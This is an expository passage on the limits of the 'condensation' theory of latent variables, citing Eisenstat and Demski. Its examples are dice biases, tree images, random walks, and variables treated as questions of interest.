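The theorem does not yet cover many realistic cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives an example in which the latents are the biases of many dice and each observation is the sum of a few rolls. He says he wants examples that are "a bit less artificial". In a picture of a tree, the shapes of the tree and a branch may be too close in scale for the strongest results to apply. For a random walk, in which a point moves up or down at random at each step, two good sets of latents needn't match one to one. Each latent in one set depends on a few in the other. Translation could still be possible, but a value attached to a single old concept would then depend on several new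 ones.

Condensation also starts from an agreed list of variables. *Condensation and Relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example, and Demski suggests thinking of the variables as questions that interest us. Two agents who want answers to the same questions may end up with the same concepts, but the theory doesn't specify which questions to ask. For example, a hospital that asked only whether patients moved, bled or survived could organise its records perfectly without a notebook on who was awake.
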